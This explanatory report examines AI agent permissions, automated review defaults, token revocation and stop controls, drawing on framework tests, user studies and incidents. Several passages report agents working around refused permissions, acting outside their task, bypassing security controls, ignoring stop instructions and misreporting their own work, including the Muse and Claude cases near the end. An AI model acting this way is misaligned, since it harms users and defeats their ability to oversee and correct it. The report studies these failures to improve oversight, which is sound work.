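Once a user had allowed Claude Cowork to read or delete files in a folder, she couldn't revoke that permission within the app. New sessions started without it, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it when she reopened them, although a warning in the app suggested otherwise. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, the only ways to revoke it permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

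Codex was more transparent because its automated review had its own visible setting, which was off by default and the user could turn off again at any time. But the setting covered every tool in a session, so she couldn't use automated review for reading files and still decide for herself about sending messages.

These trials covered a few tasks on products that change often, so they can't show how frequently each problem affects users. But a single reproducible case is enough to show that a problem exists. Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang found similar weaknesses in a broader review of 18 commercial web agents, *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026). According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the review found permissions that were too coarse, revocation options that were deceptive or missing, and a mismatch between what users authorized in the conversation and the broader authority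 the system received, as in Joan's case.

### Automated review becomes the default

Since these inspections, Anthropic has changed the default mode for most of its users. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan, and developers had to enable it before they could select it. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Version 2.1.283 removed the plan restriction for sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a popular code editor. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would also default to auto mode the next week.

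Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that users can still switch modes, and those who had already set a different default in Claude Code kept it. Anthropic also states that users' standing rules to deny an action or to ask first apply before automated review, so a programmer who wants to approve every upload herself can still require it. But she has to know she wants this and write the rule. In the cookie experiments, most people who responded left the boxes as they found them, and there is little reason to expect more effort from users of an agent that is already working.

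Sometimes an employer makes the choice for the user. Garner Health, one of the customers Anthropic describes, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Companies also have a reason besides safety to prefer auto mode. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25 percent more sets of code changes, although, as with the flagged sessions, the people who adopted it may have differed from those who didn't.

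Whether the new default gives users more protection depends on what they were doing before. For the quarter of sessions that began with checks bypassed, automated review would add a safeguard. For users who read each command, Anthropic itself calls the change "arguably a regression". The usage records suggest that the first group is large, but they don show how many users read each command, because careful and careless users both approve nearly everything.

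It is less clear whether the companies have fixed the faults that Michael and Roesner found. The November 2026 entries in Anthropic's *Release notes* list no change to the "Needs approval" setting or to how users withdraw folder access in Cowork. The October announcement at least discloses automatic approval as the policy in most Claude apps, whereas in June it happened under a label that indicated the opposite. But the announcement leaves unclear how the new default treats an action that a user has set to "Needs approval". OpenAI released a new version of Codex's automated review around the start of August, so the inspection's findings on that product may be out of date.

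The apps are gaining access to more sensitive things than code. In November, Anthropic began letting subscribers in the United States link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude to see their balances and ask questions about their money. It also began gradually releasing a feature that lets Claude send files to connected apps. The safety figures Anthropic published with the new default, including the comparison of flagged sessions, come only from Claude Code.

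## Tests of whether stopping an agent and withdrawing its access work

Most agent products give a user who links a bank account a stop button and a way to disconnect the account, but using either one may not stop work that the agent has already handed to other software.

### Four acts that feel like one

Suppose Joan asks an agent to organize a farewell dinner for a colleague. Within minutes, it has provisionally held a restaurant table, scheduled invitations to go out at nine the next morning, and assigned a second agent to find a gift. Then the colleague decides to stay. Joan can do four things that might each feel like calling everything off.

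| What Joan does | What it ends | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a permission prompt unanswered | The action waiting for her answer, for as long as she waits | Other actions in the same step, and all of the agent's access |
| Cancels the task | The agent's own work on the task, if the software can interrupt it | An action already under way, the scheduled invitations, the second agent, the token |
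| Revokes the token | New requests that use the token, once every service knows | Tokens derived from it, requests that a service has already accepted |
| Deletes what the agent has stored | The copies in that store | The token, copies held elsewhere, anything that someone has already read |

The invitations are a typical late effect. The mail service accepted them while the token was valid, so it may not check the token again in the morning.

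Quitting the app may achieve even less than canceling the task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that when a process exits, its authority may remain in remote tasks, tokens or scheduled jobs. They add that the two best-known agent protocols, MCP (which connects agents to tools) and A2A (which connects agents to each other), treat cancellation as a request. Confirmation from a service means only that it will try to cancel the work, and it may already be too late to stop it. Typing "stop" into the conversation is weaker still, because the model may read the instruction late or fail to follow it.

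Other leftovers are harder to notice. Zhou and Zhang mention saved results that remain after the right to read the original ends, and retries that repeat an action whose outcome was unknown. If the mail service sends an invitation but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may send the invitation again.

Zhang and Xu argue that revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending work, and trigger deletion of the data or limits on how long a company keeps it. Joan might expect roughly that from a button labeled "Remove access", but an account page usually controls only the credentials. Some products don't offer even that, and users of the desktop agent couldn't use the app to withdraw its access to a folder.

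For companies, South also distinguishes revoking an agent's access from removing its identity. An agent that has lost its current credentials may still have its registration and its trusted relationships with other systems, which someone could later misuse.

### How token revocation works

Under OAuth, an app usually holds two kinds of token. It presents an access token with each request and uses a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard procedure for canceling both.

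1. The app sends the token to the server that issued it, along with the app's own credentials.
2. The issuer checks those credentials and confirms that it gave the token to this app.
3. The issuer invalidates the token.
4. Depending on its policy, the issuer also invalidates related tokens.
5. The issuer reports success. If it reports instead that it is temporarily unavailable, the app must assume that the token still exists.

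The app starts this procedure, so someone who clicks "Disconnect" inside an agent's app is relying on the developer to send the request. The standard also allows users to revoke a grant directly with the issuer, as they can on Google's page of linked apps.

The fourth step is uncertain. An issuer that follows the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the standard only recommends that it can revoke access tokens. If the issuer can't revoke access tokens, the app can't renew its access but keeps its current access token until that expires. If the app submits only the access token for revocation, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and the app can then use it to get another access token.

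The third step takes effect immediately in principle, but Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that in practice some servers may receive the change before others. How soon the revocation reaches a mail or calendar service depends on the kind of token. Some tokens are only a reference, so the service has to check with the issuer what each one permits, and that check will show that the token is no longer valid. Others are self-contained, so the service can read the permissions and expiry time from the token without contacting the issuer. A service that relies on this can detect that a token has expired but not that the user has revoked it, unless the issuer notifies it separately.

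*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) describes a standard way for a service to check whether a token is active by sending it to the issuer. To save time, the service may store the issuer's answer and reuse it, but the stored answer can go out of date.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a token lasts 60 minutes, the user revokes it after 10, and the agent makes one call every 5 seconds to a service that checks only the expiry time. The number of further calls it can make is

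(60 – 10) × 60 ÷ 5 = 600

If each call deleted one email, Joan could lose 600 messages after revoking the agent's access. Other designs leave much less room.

| How the service checks the token | Longest time it can still work | Further calls, at one every 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry only, 60-minute token revoked after 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 600 |
| Expiry only, 5-minute token revoked as soon as it is issued | 5 minutes | 60 |
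| Asks the issuer and reuses the answer for a minute | 1 minute | 12 |
| Asks the issuer every time | None | 0 |

The last row applies only if the issuer's own servers update at once, and it excludes calls already in progress. The figures are illustrative, not measurements of Gmail or any other service.

Time limits also protect less as agents get faster. An agent making ten calls a second can make 3,000 in five minutes. South therefore suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows. A credential good for 20 operations permits at most 20 more, however fast the agent works and however late the revocation arrives. But credentials would then need frequent renewal, and an agent working through Joan's nine thousand emails one at a time would need 450 of them.

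### Tokens passed to other agents

Revocation gets harder when an agent shares its authority. A main agent may not have to contact the issuer to pass on a narrowed token, such as one that lets the gift-finding agent search shops but not open Joan's mail. If it doesn't, the issuer has no list of copies to cancel. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved", because there is no clear way to send a revocation quickly down a chain of these tokens.

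Systems that record which token came from which can revoke access more thoroughly. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of Vault, a program that companies use to manage credentials. Revoking a token in Vault normally also revokes the tokens created from it, but an "orphan" token has no parent and so survives.

Revoking a token and everything below it can also cancel too much. Suppose Joan and her husband have each authorized the same travel agent, and only Joan withdraws her authorization. Shutting the agent down would cancel his trip as well. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent line of authorization remains valid.

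### What six agent frameworks do when they stop

Developers often build agents with frameworks, which supply ready-made parts such as approval prompts and stop buttons. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for four properties that users would probably take for granted.

- While a run waits for approval, none of its sensitive actions goes through.
- An action that the user rejects never happens.
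- When a paused run resumes, it doesn't repeat actions that it has already completed.
- Once the user has seen that a run was canceled or timed out, nothing further from it takes effect.

Khan wrote small test programs that contained no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Each program recorded an action as it happened, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation. None of the six frameworks had all four properties.

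| Framework | Parallel action went through during an approval pause | Completed action repeated after resuming | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
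| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

The first column is the most serious because it concerns the control people use for irreversible actions. Suppose the dinner agent plans to release the restaurant table and email the guests in the same step, and the developer has attached an approval prompt to releasing the table. The framework pauses the part of the program that handles the table, but the part that handles the email keeps running, so the guests get the message while Joan is still reading the prompt. If she clicks "No" because the dinner is back on, it is too late to stop the email.

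The user couldn't have prevented this by answering faster, because in every framework where it happened, the parallel action finished before the software could accept an answer. In one demonstration, a real web request reached a server on the same machine about half a second before the program delivered the user's rejection.

Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph. Pausing for approval blocked all 363 actions that depended on the approval and all 331 parallel actions due in later steps, but all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request still ran during the pause. Developers are therefore much better protected if they put a separate approval check before every sensitive action than if they expect a single prompt to freeze the whole agent.

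The gap in the first column may be a deliberate design choice rather than a fault. Khan accepts this and calls the gap a mismatch between what the controls imply and what they do. The frameworks never formally promised that a pause would stop every task, and running independent tasks in parallel is useful. But LangGraph's documentation describes the feature as pausing "graph execution", meaning the whole workflow, and one of its maintainers has filed an issue about the missing barrier for runs with several pending requests. The mismatch matters most to users, who see a prompt and cannot tell which parts of the program have paused.

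Results in the other columns vary more. The two versions of LangGraph repeated work because they restart the interrupted step from its beginning. If that step charged a card before asking for approval, resuming it would charge the card again. Three other frameworks avoided this by saving completed work. In the Python frameworks, cancellation failed when a tool was running on a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt. Khan also tested interruptible tools in three of these frameworks, and those tools stopped cleanly. A user can't tell from the stop button which kind of tool is running.

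The toolkits differed most in how they handled deadlines. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late action had taken effect, while OpenAI's toolkit refused to set a deadline for the kind of tool it couldn't interrupt. Refusing may inconvenience developers, but it avoids giving users a control that doesn't work.

Khan is an independent researcher who also offers a repair for these problems, so he had some incentive to find them. But he published the programs, named the exact versions he tested, and got the same results in at least three computing environments. The results cover releases current in mid-2026, and the developers may have changed the frameworks since then. Khan couldn't test closed commercial products in the same way.

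### How often models trigger the fault

A parallel action can run during a pause only if the agent requests two things at once. Khan measured how often four real models made such paired requests, running each model 300 times on three tasks that he chose because they tended to produce them. When a model requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup, the test program put the approval request on one branch of a LangGraph workflow and the consequential action on another.

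The action went through during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18 percent. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. Whenever a model made the two requests together, the action went through. This was nearly inevitable because the test program had left the action outside the paused branch. The models differed in how often they combined the requests, and DeepSeek's model never did.

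Khan ran GPT-4o and a Claude model on ordinary tasks, using simulated shop and airline customer-service conversations designed by other researchers. The models produced 71 batches of requests that included an action needing approval, and none also contained a harmless lookup. With so few batches, the true rate of such mixed batches could still be as high as about 4 percent. The models usually gathered information first and then acted one step at a time.

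GPT-4o did request a riskier combination in 9 of its 52 batches, pairing two actions that would each change something, so a prompt about one wouldn't necessarily have held back the other. Claude never did this. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that called for two independent actions, such as releasing software and notifying a colleague, it requested both together in all 500 runs. Khan chose those jobs because they called for two actions, but such jobs aren't unusual. In the customer-service tests, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks required at least two changes.

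The risk therefore depends heavily on the job and the model. An agent that sorts mail one message at a time may never trigger the fault, while one that issues refunds and writes to customers could trigger it regularly. Newer models may behave differently from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. If they make more requests in parallel to save time, the fault will become more common without a change to the frameworks.

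Khan found 13 public reports of failed stop controls in the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concerned repeated work, five concerned parallel approval requests, and two concerned cancellation, including a LlamaIndex process that ran to completion after its user had canceled it. None describes an action going through while someone was deciding whether to approve it. People may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, but the reports don't confirm that it has happened outside a test. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these reports, because the number of runs that went well is unknown.

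### When revocation is complete

Khan's tests cover one agent program at a time. Joan's dinner involves a mail service, a restaurant's booking system and a second agent, and each may correctly report that it has nothing left to do while a job is still passing between two of them. This can happen when the sender reports that it has no outgoing messages just before it sends one, and the receiver reports that it has no incoming messages just before that message arrives.

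In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a definition of complete revocation that takes this into account. It concerns one grant of authority, such as Joan's permission to organize the dinner, and doesn't require all the software involved to stop. The procedure works roughly as follows.

1. The system that issued the grant marks it as retired, so that nobody can create new tokens or tasks from it.
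2. Each service sets up a barrier at the point where an action becomes final. From then on, it rejects anything that relies on the retired grant.
3. Each service accounts for what it accepted before its barrier went up.
4. The services match every job that one of them sent to another against a record that the receiver accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.
5. Work that someone else has also authorized may continue, but only after the system explicitly moves it to that person's authority.

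A checker then gives one of three verdicts. "Complete" means that every service has supplied the required evidence and nothing is outstanding. "Not complete" means that the evidence shows something is still active, such as an invitation that can still go out. "Cannot tell" means that some evidence is missing or contradictory. The checker never gives "complete" while a service hasn't answered, no matter how long it has waited.

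The third verdict is the most useful part of the proposal for users, because ordinary software tends to treat the lack of a response as success. An "Access removed" notice on an account page may be correct for that service, but the service usually has no information about the restaurant. An accurate message might read, "Your email is disconnected. We can't tell whether the restaurant booking is still active."

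Zhu and Wang built a working version and tested it on 17 cases. The most instructive cases used the same scheduled action and changed only the way of stopping it.

| Method of stopping | Cases | Result for the scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, which the agent confirmed | 2 | Went through both times |
| Retiring the grant at its source | 1 | Went through |
| Retiring the grant and setting up a barrier where the action becomes final | 2 | Blocked both times |

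The barrier also still worked after a restart, and it blocked a process that had started earlier and was using old information. All 17 cases came out as expected, and a separately written checker rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

The test ran entirely locally, used harmless records in place of real actions, and involved no outside provider. The cases therefore confirm that the design works as intended when every component follows it. They can't show how often a canceled job continues at real companies, or whether those companies could supply the evidence the method needs.

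That evidence is hard to produce because every service the grant can reach has to list the pending jobs that depend on the grant, track where they came from, and enforce a barrier. Zhu and Wang prove that if one service can neither list the jobs nor enforce the barrier, no outside observer can always reach the right verdict, and the only safe answer is "cannot tell". A small restaurant's booking system would probably force that answer for the entire dinner. Even large services have little reason to do the extra work for an agent that a customer has just disconnected, unless a law or a certification scheme like the one Zhang and Xu propose requires it.

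"Complete" means only that the retired grant can't cause any new action. Earlier actions may still stand, and information that someone has already seen may still exist. She may also still owe the restaurant for the table, since legal authority can outlast a revocation that the other party hasn't heard about.

### Repairs and what they depend on

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that every action has to pass through before it reaches the outside world. SoundGate holds an action until the user decides, and it blocks actions she rejects, duplicates, and anything from a canceled run. The agent framework can still run its parallel branches, but the branches' actions can't take effect unless SoundGate lets them through. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause.

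The gate also barely slowed legitimate work. In 20 simulated shop conversations, it allowed all 20 of the agent's changes and added about a thousandth of a second to each. Khan tested it with automatic approval, so the delay doesn't include the time a person would take to respond.

The gate can only stop actions that go through it, so a tool that a developer forgets to connect can act freely. Khan's remedy is to have the operating system block all network connections except the one to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error that the developer will notice. This works on Linux, and it needs further restrictions for tools that act by changing shared files. The gate also has to recognize a repeated action as the same one. If the agent labels each attempt differently, the gate will treat a second charge as a new purchase.

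Even a perfect gate only enforces what the user decides, so it wouldn't have helped the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An action can also have several stages. If Joan approves a hold on her card and later rejects the charge, the gate prevents the charge but doesn't release the hold.

Khan also tested Temporal, an established system for running long jobs reliably, which some developers may hope will avoid these problems. Temporal didn't repeat completed work, but a parallel action still went through while the program waited for approval. Khan doesn't count this as a broken promise, because Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that the action would be held. A canceled job stopped properly only if it regularly checked in with Temporal, because the cancellation is delivered through those check-ins.

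Short-lived tokens are simpler and already part of ordinary OAuth practice. They limit the delay even when a service never learns of the revocation, provided that the issuer also cancels the refresh token. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a similar method for chains of agents, in which a sub-agent can use its credentials only while its parent agent keeps proving that it is still active. If the proofs stop, the sub-agent's authority expires within a known time, as long as the system's assumptions about timing and keys hold. Neither method affects a request that a service has already accepted, so invitations scheduled for nine could still go out after Joan's token expires at midnight.

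To stop those scheduled messages, the mail service would have to check that the permission behind each one is still valid before sending it, as Zhu and Wang's barrier does. The service needs to record which grant each message came from and check it against an up-to-date list of revoked grants. If it can't reach that list, it must either hold back a message that may be legitimate or risk sending one that the user has withdrawn.

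| Repair | Late effects it can prevent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| External gate | Parallel, repeated and canceled actions of one agent | Every tool going through the gate |
| Short-lived token | Most new requests after revocation | Canceling the refresh token as well |
| Limit on operations | All but a fixed number of new requests | Someone counting operations and renewing the credential |
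| Credentials tied to a parent agent | Sub-agents that carry on alone | Regular proofs that the parent is active |
| Check at the moment of effect | Scheduled and queued actions | Each service tracking the source of its pending jobs |

These repairs complement each other. A careful developer could put a gate around the agent and give it short-lived tokens without anyone else's help, which would address much of what Khan found. The checks on scheduled and queued work will probably be adopted more slowly and unevenly, because the services that hold that work must cooperate.

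With better enforcement, designers would also have to decide what "stop" should cover, because instructions to stop can be underspecified, just like instructions to start. Joan wants the invitations canceled because the dinner is off. But if she disconnected the agent only because she had finished with it, she might want the mail filters and out-of-office reply it set up to keep working. A revocation that ended everything the agent had set up could do as much damage as one that ended too little.

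A disconnect screen could deal with this by listing what is still pending (three invitations, a table for eight, a search for a gift) and letting Joan choose what to cancel. The question would be short and about familiar things, and she would already be paying attention. The list would be only as complete as the records behind it, so it should also name any services that haven't replied.

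## Interviews, user reports and incidents

A list of pending work helps a user who has already decided to stop an agent. Many users say they don't know enough about what their agent is doing to decide whether to stop it, or that they no longer check. Their accounts are weak evidence of how often controls fail, but they help explain why people approve requests and what surprises them afterwards.

### Why programmers approve requests

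For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the interviewees' habits were common. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission prompts, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skim them, and 21 percent approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

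Most participants had firm views about what an agent should be allowed to do. Ninety-eight percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Sixty-two percent said they would never give an agent sensitive data, 59 percent ruled out access to email and other personal information, and 56 percent ruled out administrator control of the computer. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

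Users find it hard to keep reviewing an agent's actions carefully during a working day. One interviewee said that approving everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. In the survey, one third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The true share is probably higher, since people seldom notice their own attention slipping.

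Past approvals can be ambiguous, which is a problem for software that learns permissions from them, such as the data-sharing predictor built by Wu and colleagues. A programmer who has approved thirty uploads may trust the agent with uploads, or may only have wanted the prompts to go away, and the record looks the same in both cases. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval shouldn't by itself count as evidence that the user wants the same answer in future. Yan suggests offering the user a narrow rule, which at least gives her a chance to read it, but if she is tired, she may accept it just to make the prompts go away.

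The study relies on self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers found through professional contacts and social media. Some of the answers seem to overstate how well people understand their agents. In the survey, 73 percent said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half the interviewees, who had to explain their answers, described partial understanding or none.

### Refusals and unseen work

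One interviewee was debugging a program with OpenAI's Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the programmer refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the programmer said.

Codex hadn't necessarily broken a rule. Agents commonly look for another route after a refusal, and Claude Code's automated review instructs the agent to do so. If the programmer objected only to one command, a safer alternative was welcome, but if the objection was to the whole approach, Codex had disregarded it. A "No" button doesn't distinguish between these objections. Salerno and colleagues suggest that it should, so that a user could forbid an agent either to read her password file or to do anything that would require her password.

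Other interviewees described agents that stayed within their access but did more than users wanted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others as well. Another found that an agent had added extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces a project.

Users can easily miss such changes. In the survey, 63 percent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee said it was impossible to tell what sub-agents, the helpers that a main agent starts, were doing or what instructions they had. While 58 percent of respondents wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, 42 percent already skip its reasoning or stop reading it early because of time pressure, fatigue or volume. Users would probably not read a longer log either, unless it highlighted the actions that fell outside the task.

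### Regret over an email that the user asked for

People may also find that they gave an agent more authority than they were comfortable with. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer-science undergraduates tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. They completed five tasks using invented documents and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5.

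| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the risky part of the task was that the agent sent the email without showing it to them, and 18 wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit approval.

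However, the task was to draft the email *and send it*. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message but thought it should still have waited for a review, in case something needed adding or removing. Under agency law, a human assistant given that instruction would have had authority to send the email. The students wanted to decide again once they could see the draft. Their regret is therefore better evidence that people give unintentionally broad instructions than that the agent overreached.

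The email also got the lowest rating for success, so its quality may explain some of the lost trust. The researchers framed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, but the agent only identified the right file and submitted nothing. They acknowledge that the study can't separate the effect of an irreversible action from the effect of one that another person sees. The results still support showing a preview before sending a message, even when the user has asked the agent to send it.

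Some surprises could have been addressed with something simpler than a prompt. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder. One complained that the agent had not mentioned this, and a single line in its answer would have been enough.

### Complaints about exceeded authority

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) looked for such complaints on a much larger scale, using 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers used a language model to find delegation failures, cases where an agent handled its task in a way the user hadn't expected. They excluded complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough. The model identified 4,367 posts, or 2.7 percent, which described 6,623 failures in 23 categories.

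The categories closest to overreach form a group of six, with 1,037 failures, or 15.7 percent of the total.

| What users said the agent did | Failures | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Acted outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a safety or security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have proceeded | 81 | 1.2% |
| Went beyond its role, such as from advising to editing | 52 | 0.8% |
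| Started needless sub-agents or gave them too much power | 42 | 0.6% |

An agent that asks too often isn't exceeding its authority, and leaving out those 81 cases lowers the share to 14.4 percent. But some failures elsewhere in the taxonomy also concern what users had allowed. Agents ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0 percent of the failures and departed from the expected course of the work in 11.5 percent. Reviewing a plan protects the user only if the agent then follows it. The researchers paraphrase one user as writing, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

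In another 10.3 percent of the failures, the agent misreported its own actions, usually by claiming to have done work it hadn't. A user who checks for overreach by reading the agent's summary may therefore be misled.

None of these percentages tells a user how likely a failure is. The number of posts about a particular failure depends on four things:

posts = *N* · *f* · *d* · *r*

Here *N* is the number of tasks people delegate, *f* is the share in which the failure occurs, *d* is the chance that the user notices it, and *r* is the chance that a user who notices writes about it. In this example, *N* is a million and the rates are invented. If agents ask a needless question in one task in ten, every affected user notices, and one in 10,000 of them posts about it, there will be ten posts. If agents wrongly delete something in one task in 10,000, half the affected users notice, and one in five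 of those who notice posts about it, there will also be ten posts, even though needless questions are a thousand times as common.

The corpus is also far from representative of users. Programming communities were among the largest and most active, while the researchers found little activity in communities about administrative work. In a test on 95 posts, the model detected only about two thirds of the failures that human readers found, though its detections were rarely wrong. The corpus is good evidence that each kind of failure occurs, since many people described them independently and in detail.

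### Which failures users notice

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories and said whether each kind of failure had happened to them, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

The answers confirm that Reddit is a poor guide to how common each failure is. Ranking failures by the number of Reddit reports and by the share of people who had experienced them gave almost unrelated results (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Unprompted recall was also a poor guide. When the researchers asked for an example before showing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific delegation failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it said they had experienced it.

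Users generally thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice, with a correlation of –0.61 between severity and visibility across the categories. They rated bypassing a security control most severe, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing private information at 4.14. They also rated acting without asking and handing too much power to sub-agents as both severe and hard to notice. Asking too often was among the least severe, at 1.93.

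These are mostly judgments about visibility, not tests of it, and many respondents were imagining failures they had never experienced. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did. A larger share of the ratings for rarer failures came from people imagining them, so this difference alone could produce part of the correlation. Still, the correlation fits the experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which agents finished the job but broke constraints that the user had left out.

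Reports of experience also miss failures that people never discovered. Only five of the 17 people who rated bypassed security controls said they had experienced this, and one of 14 said the same about exposed information, but the true numbers may be higher.

Users who had experienced failures most often proposed rewording their instructions, which made up 36 percent of their longer-term remedies. Rewording is the easiest change, but it isn't enforceable. For failures of authority, they were more inclined to change the agent's permissions.

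### Incidents in people's accounts

Press reports are no better for estimating how often agents fail, because journalists have no reason to write about an agent that tidied an inbox correctly. But a detailed case can prove that a failure happens with real accounts and show which control failed.

One AI safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it deleted email without confirming and didn't stop when told to. Both safeguards appear to have been messages to the model, so nothing outside the model could block the deletions, and the researcher's expertise evidently didn't make up for that.

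Another case shows how access granted to separate agents can merge. In October 2026, Business Insider reported that an agent handling the personal finances of Shane Mac, a chief executive, had posted his bank details in a company channel. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that the product, Grok Bot, exposed his balances and spending after several agents had shared one cloud computer. The product's documentation, Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, warns that files and sign-ins on the shared computer "aren't isolated per Bot", although a user who sets up one agent for her money and another for her office may think their access is separate. The files and sign-ins can also remain after a user deletes a bot, so someone who deletes the finance agent after a leak could leave the bank sign-in behind unless she clears it separately.

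In the best-documented case, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarizes The Guardian's September report on the case. A buyer named Usman agreed on a price, received Robb's address and arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter. When he texted that he was outside, Robb's account replied, "yep I'm here!" Nobody came out, and he left after 20 minutes. Robb knew nothing about the sale or the visit. He later said, "I kind of went into it like a guinea pig" (quoted in Sataua, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, 2026).

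Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but he says he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers, negotiate for him or accept low offers. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted that when the story broke, it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used authorization it already had. Jumali (2026), in *Muse AI Meta Bagikan Alamat Rumah Pengguna, Ini yang Terjadi*, traces the incident to a misinterpreted permission setting. According to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Guardian's report, *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), Meta's David Singleton responded that in other, similar complaints, the company had repeatedly found that Muse was following users' direct instructions.

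Muse's design makes it plausible that the software misread what Robb had permitted. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse compares each proposed action with its existing policies and prompts the user only if none of them covers the action. If the software treated the pickup location as permission to tell buyers where to come, the check could have worked as designed without prompting Robb.

Sharing the address is also the least clear part of the agent's overreach. A pickup location is meant for buyers, and a human assistant with authority to close the sale could reasonably have passed it on. The agent's authority to close the sale without asking is much harder to establish, and no sensible reading of Robb's settings would have allowed it to tell a stranger at the door that he was at home.

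Revoking Muse's access could not have taken the address back from Usman or erased what the agent had already read. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card can read the card's whole transaction history within seconds. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, let users turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but doing so doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received.

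CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal agents at work in customers' accounts. Some of these agents tried to take actions that seemed independent of the customer's instructions, according to an Axios report based on unnamed sources and quoted in Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026). That judgment must be partly guesswork, because a bank can see what an agent does but usually not what the customer told it to do.

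### Incidents at the companies that build agents

AI companies have the same trouble with their own agents. *Why AI agents go rogue* (Alexis, 2026) treats the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed as a new challenge for finance chiefs. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some run by US government agencies, in ways nobody had intended. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as the programmer using Codex described. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

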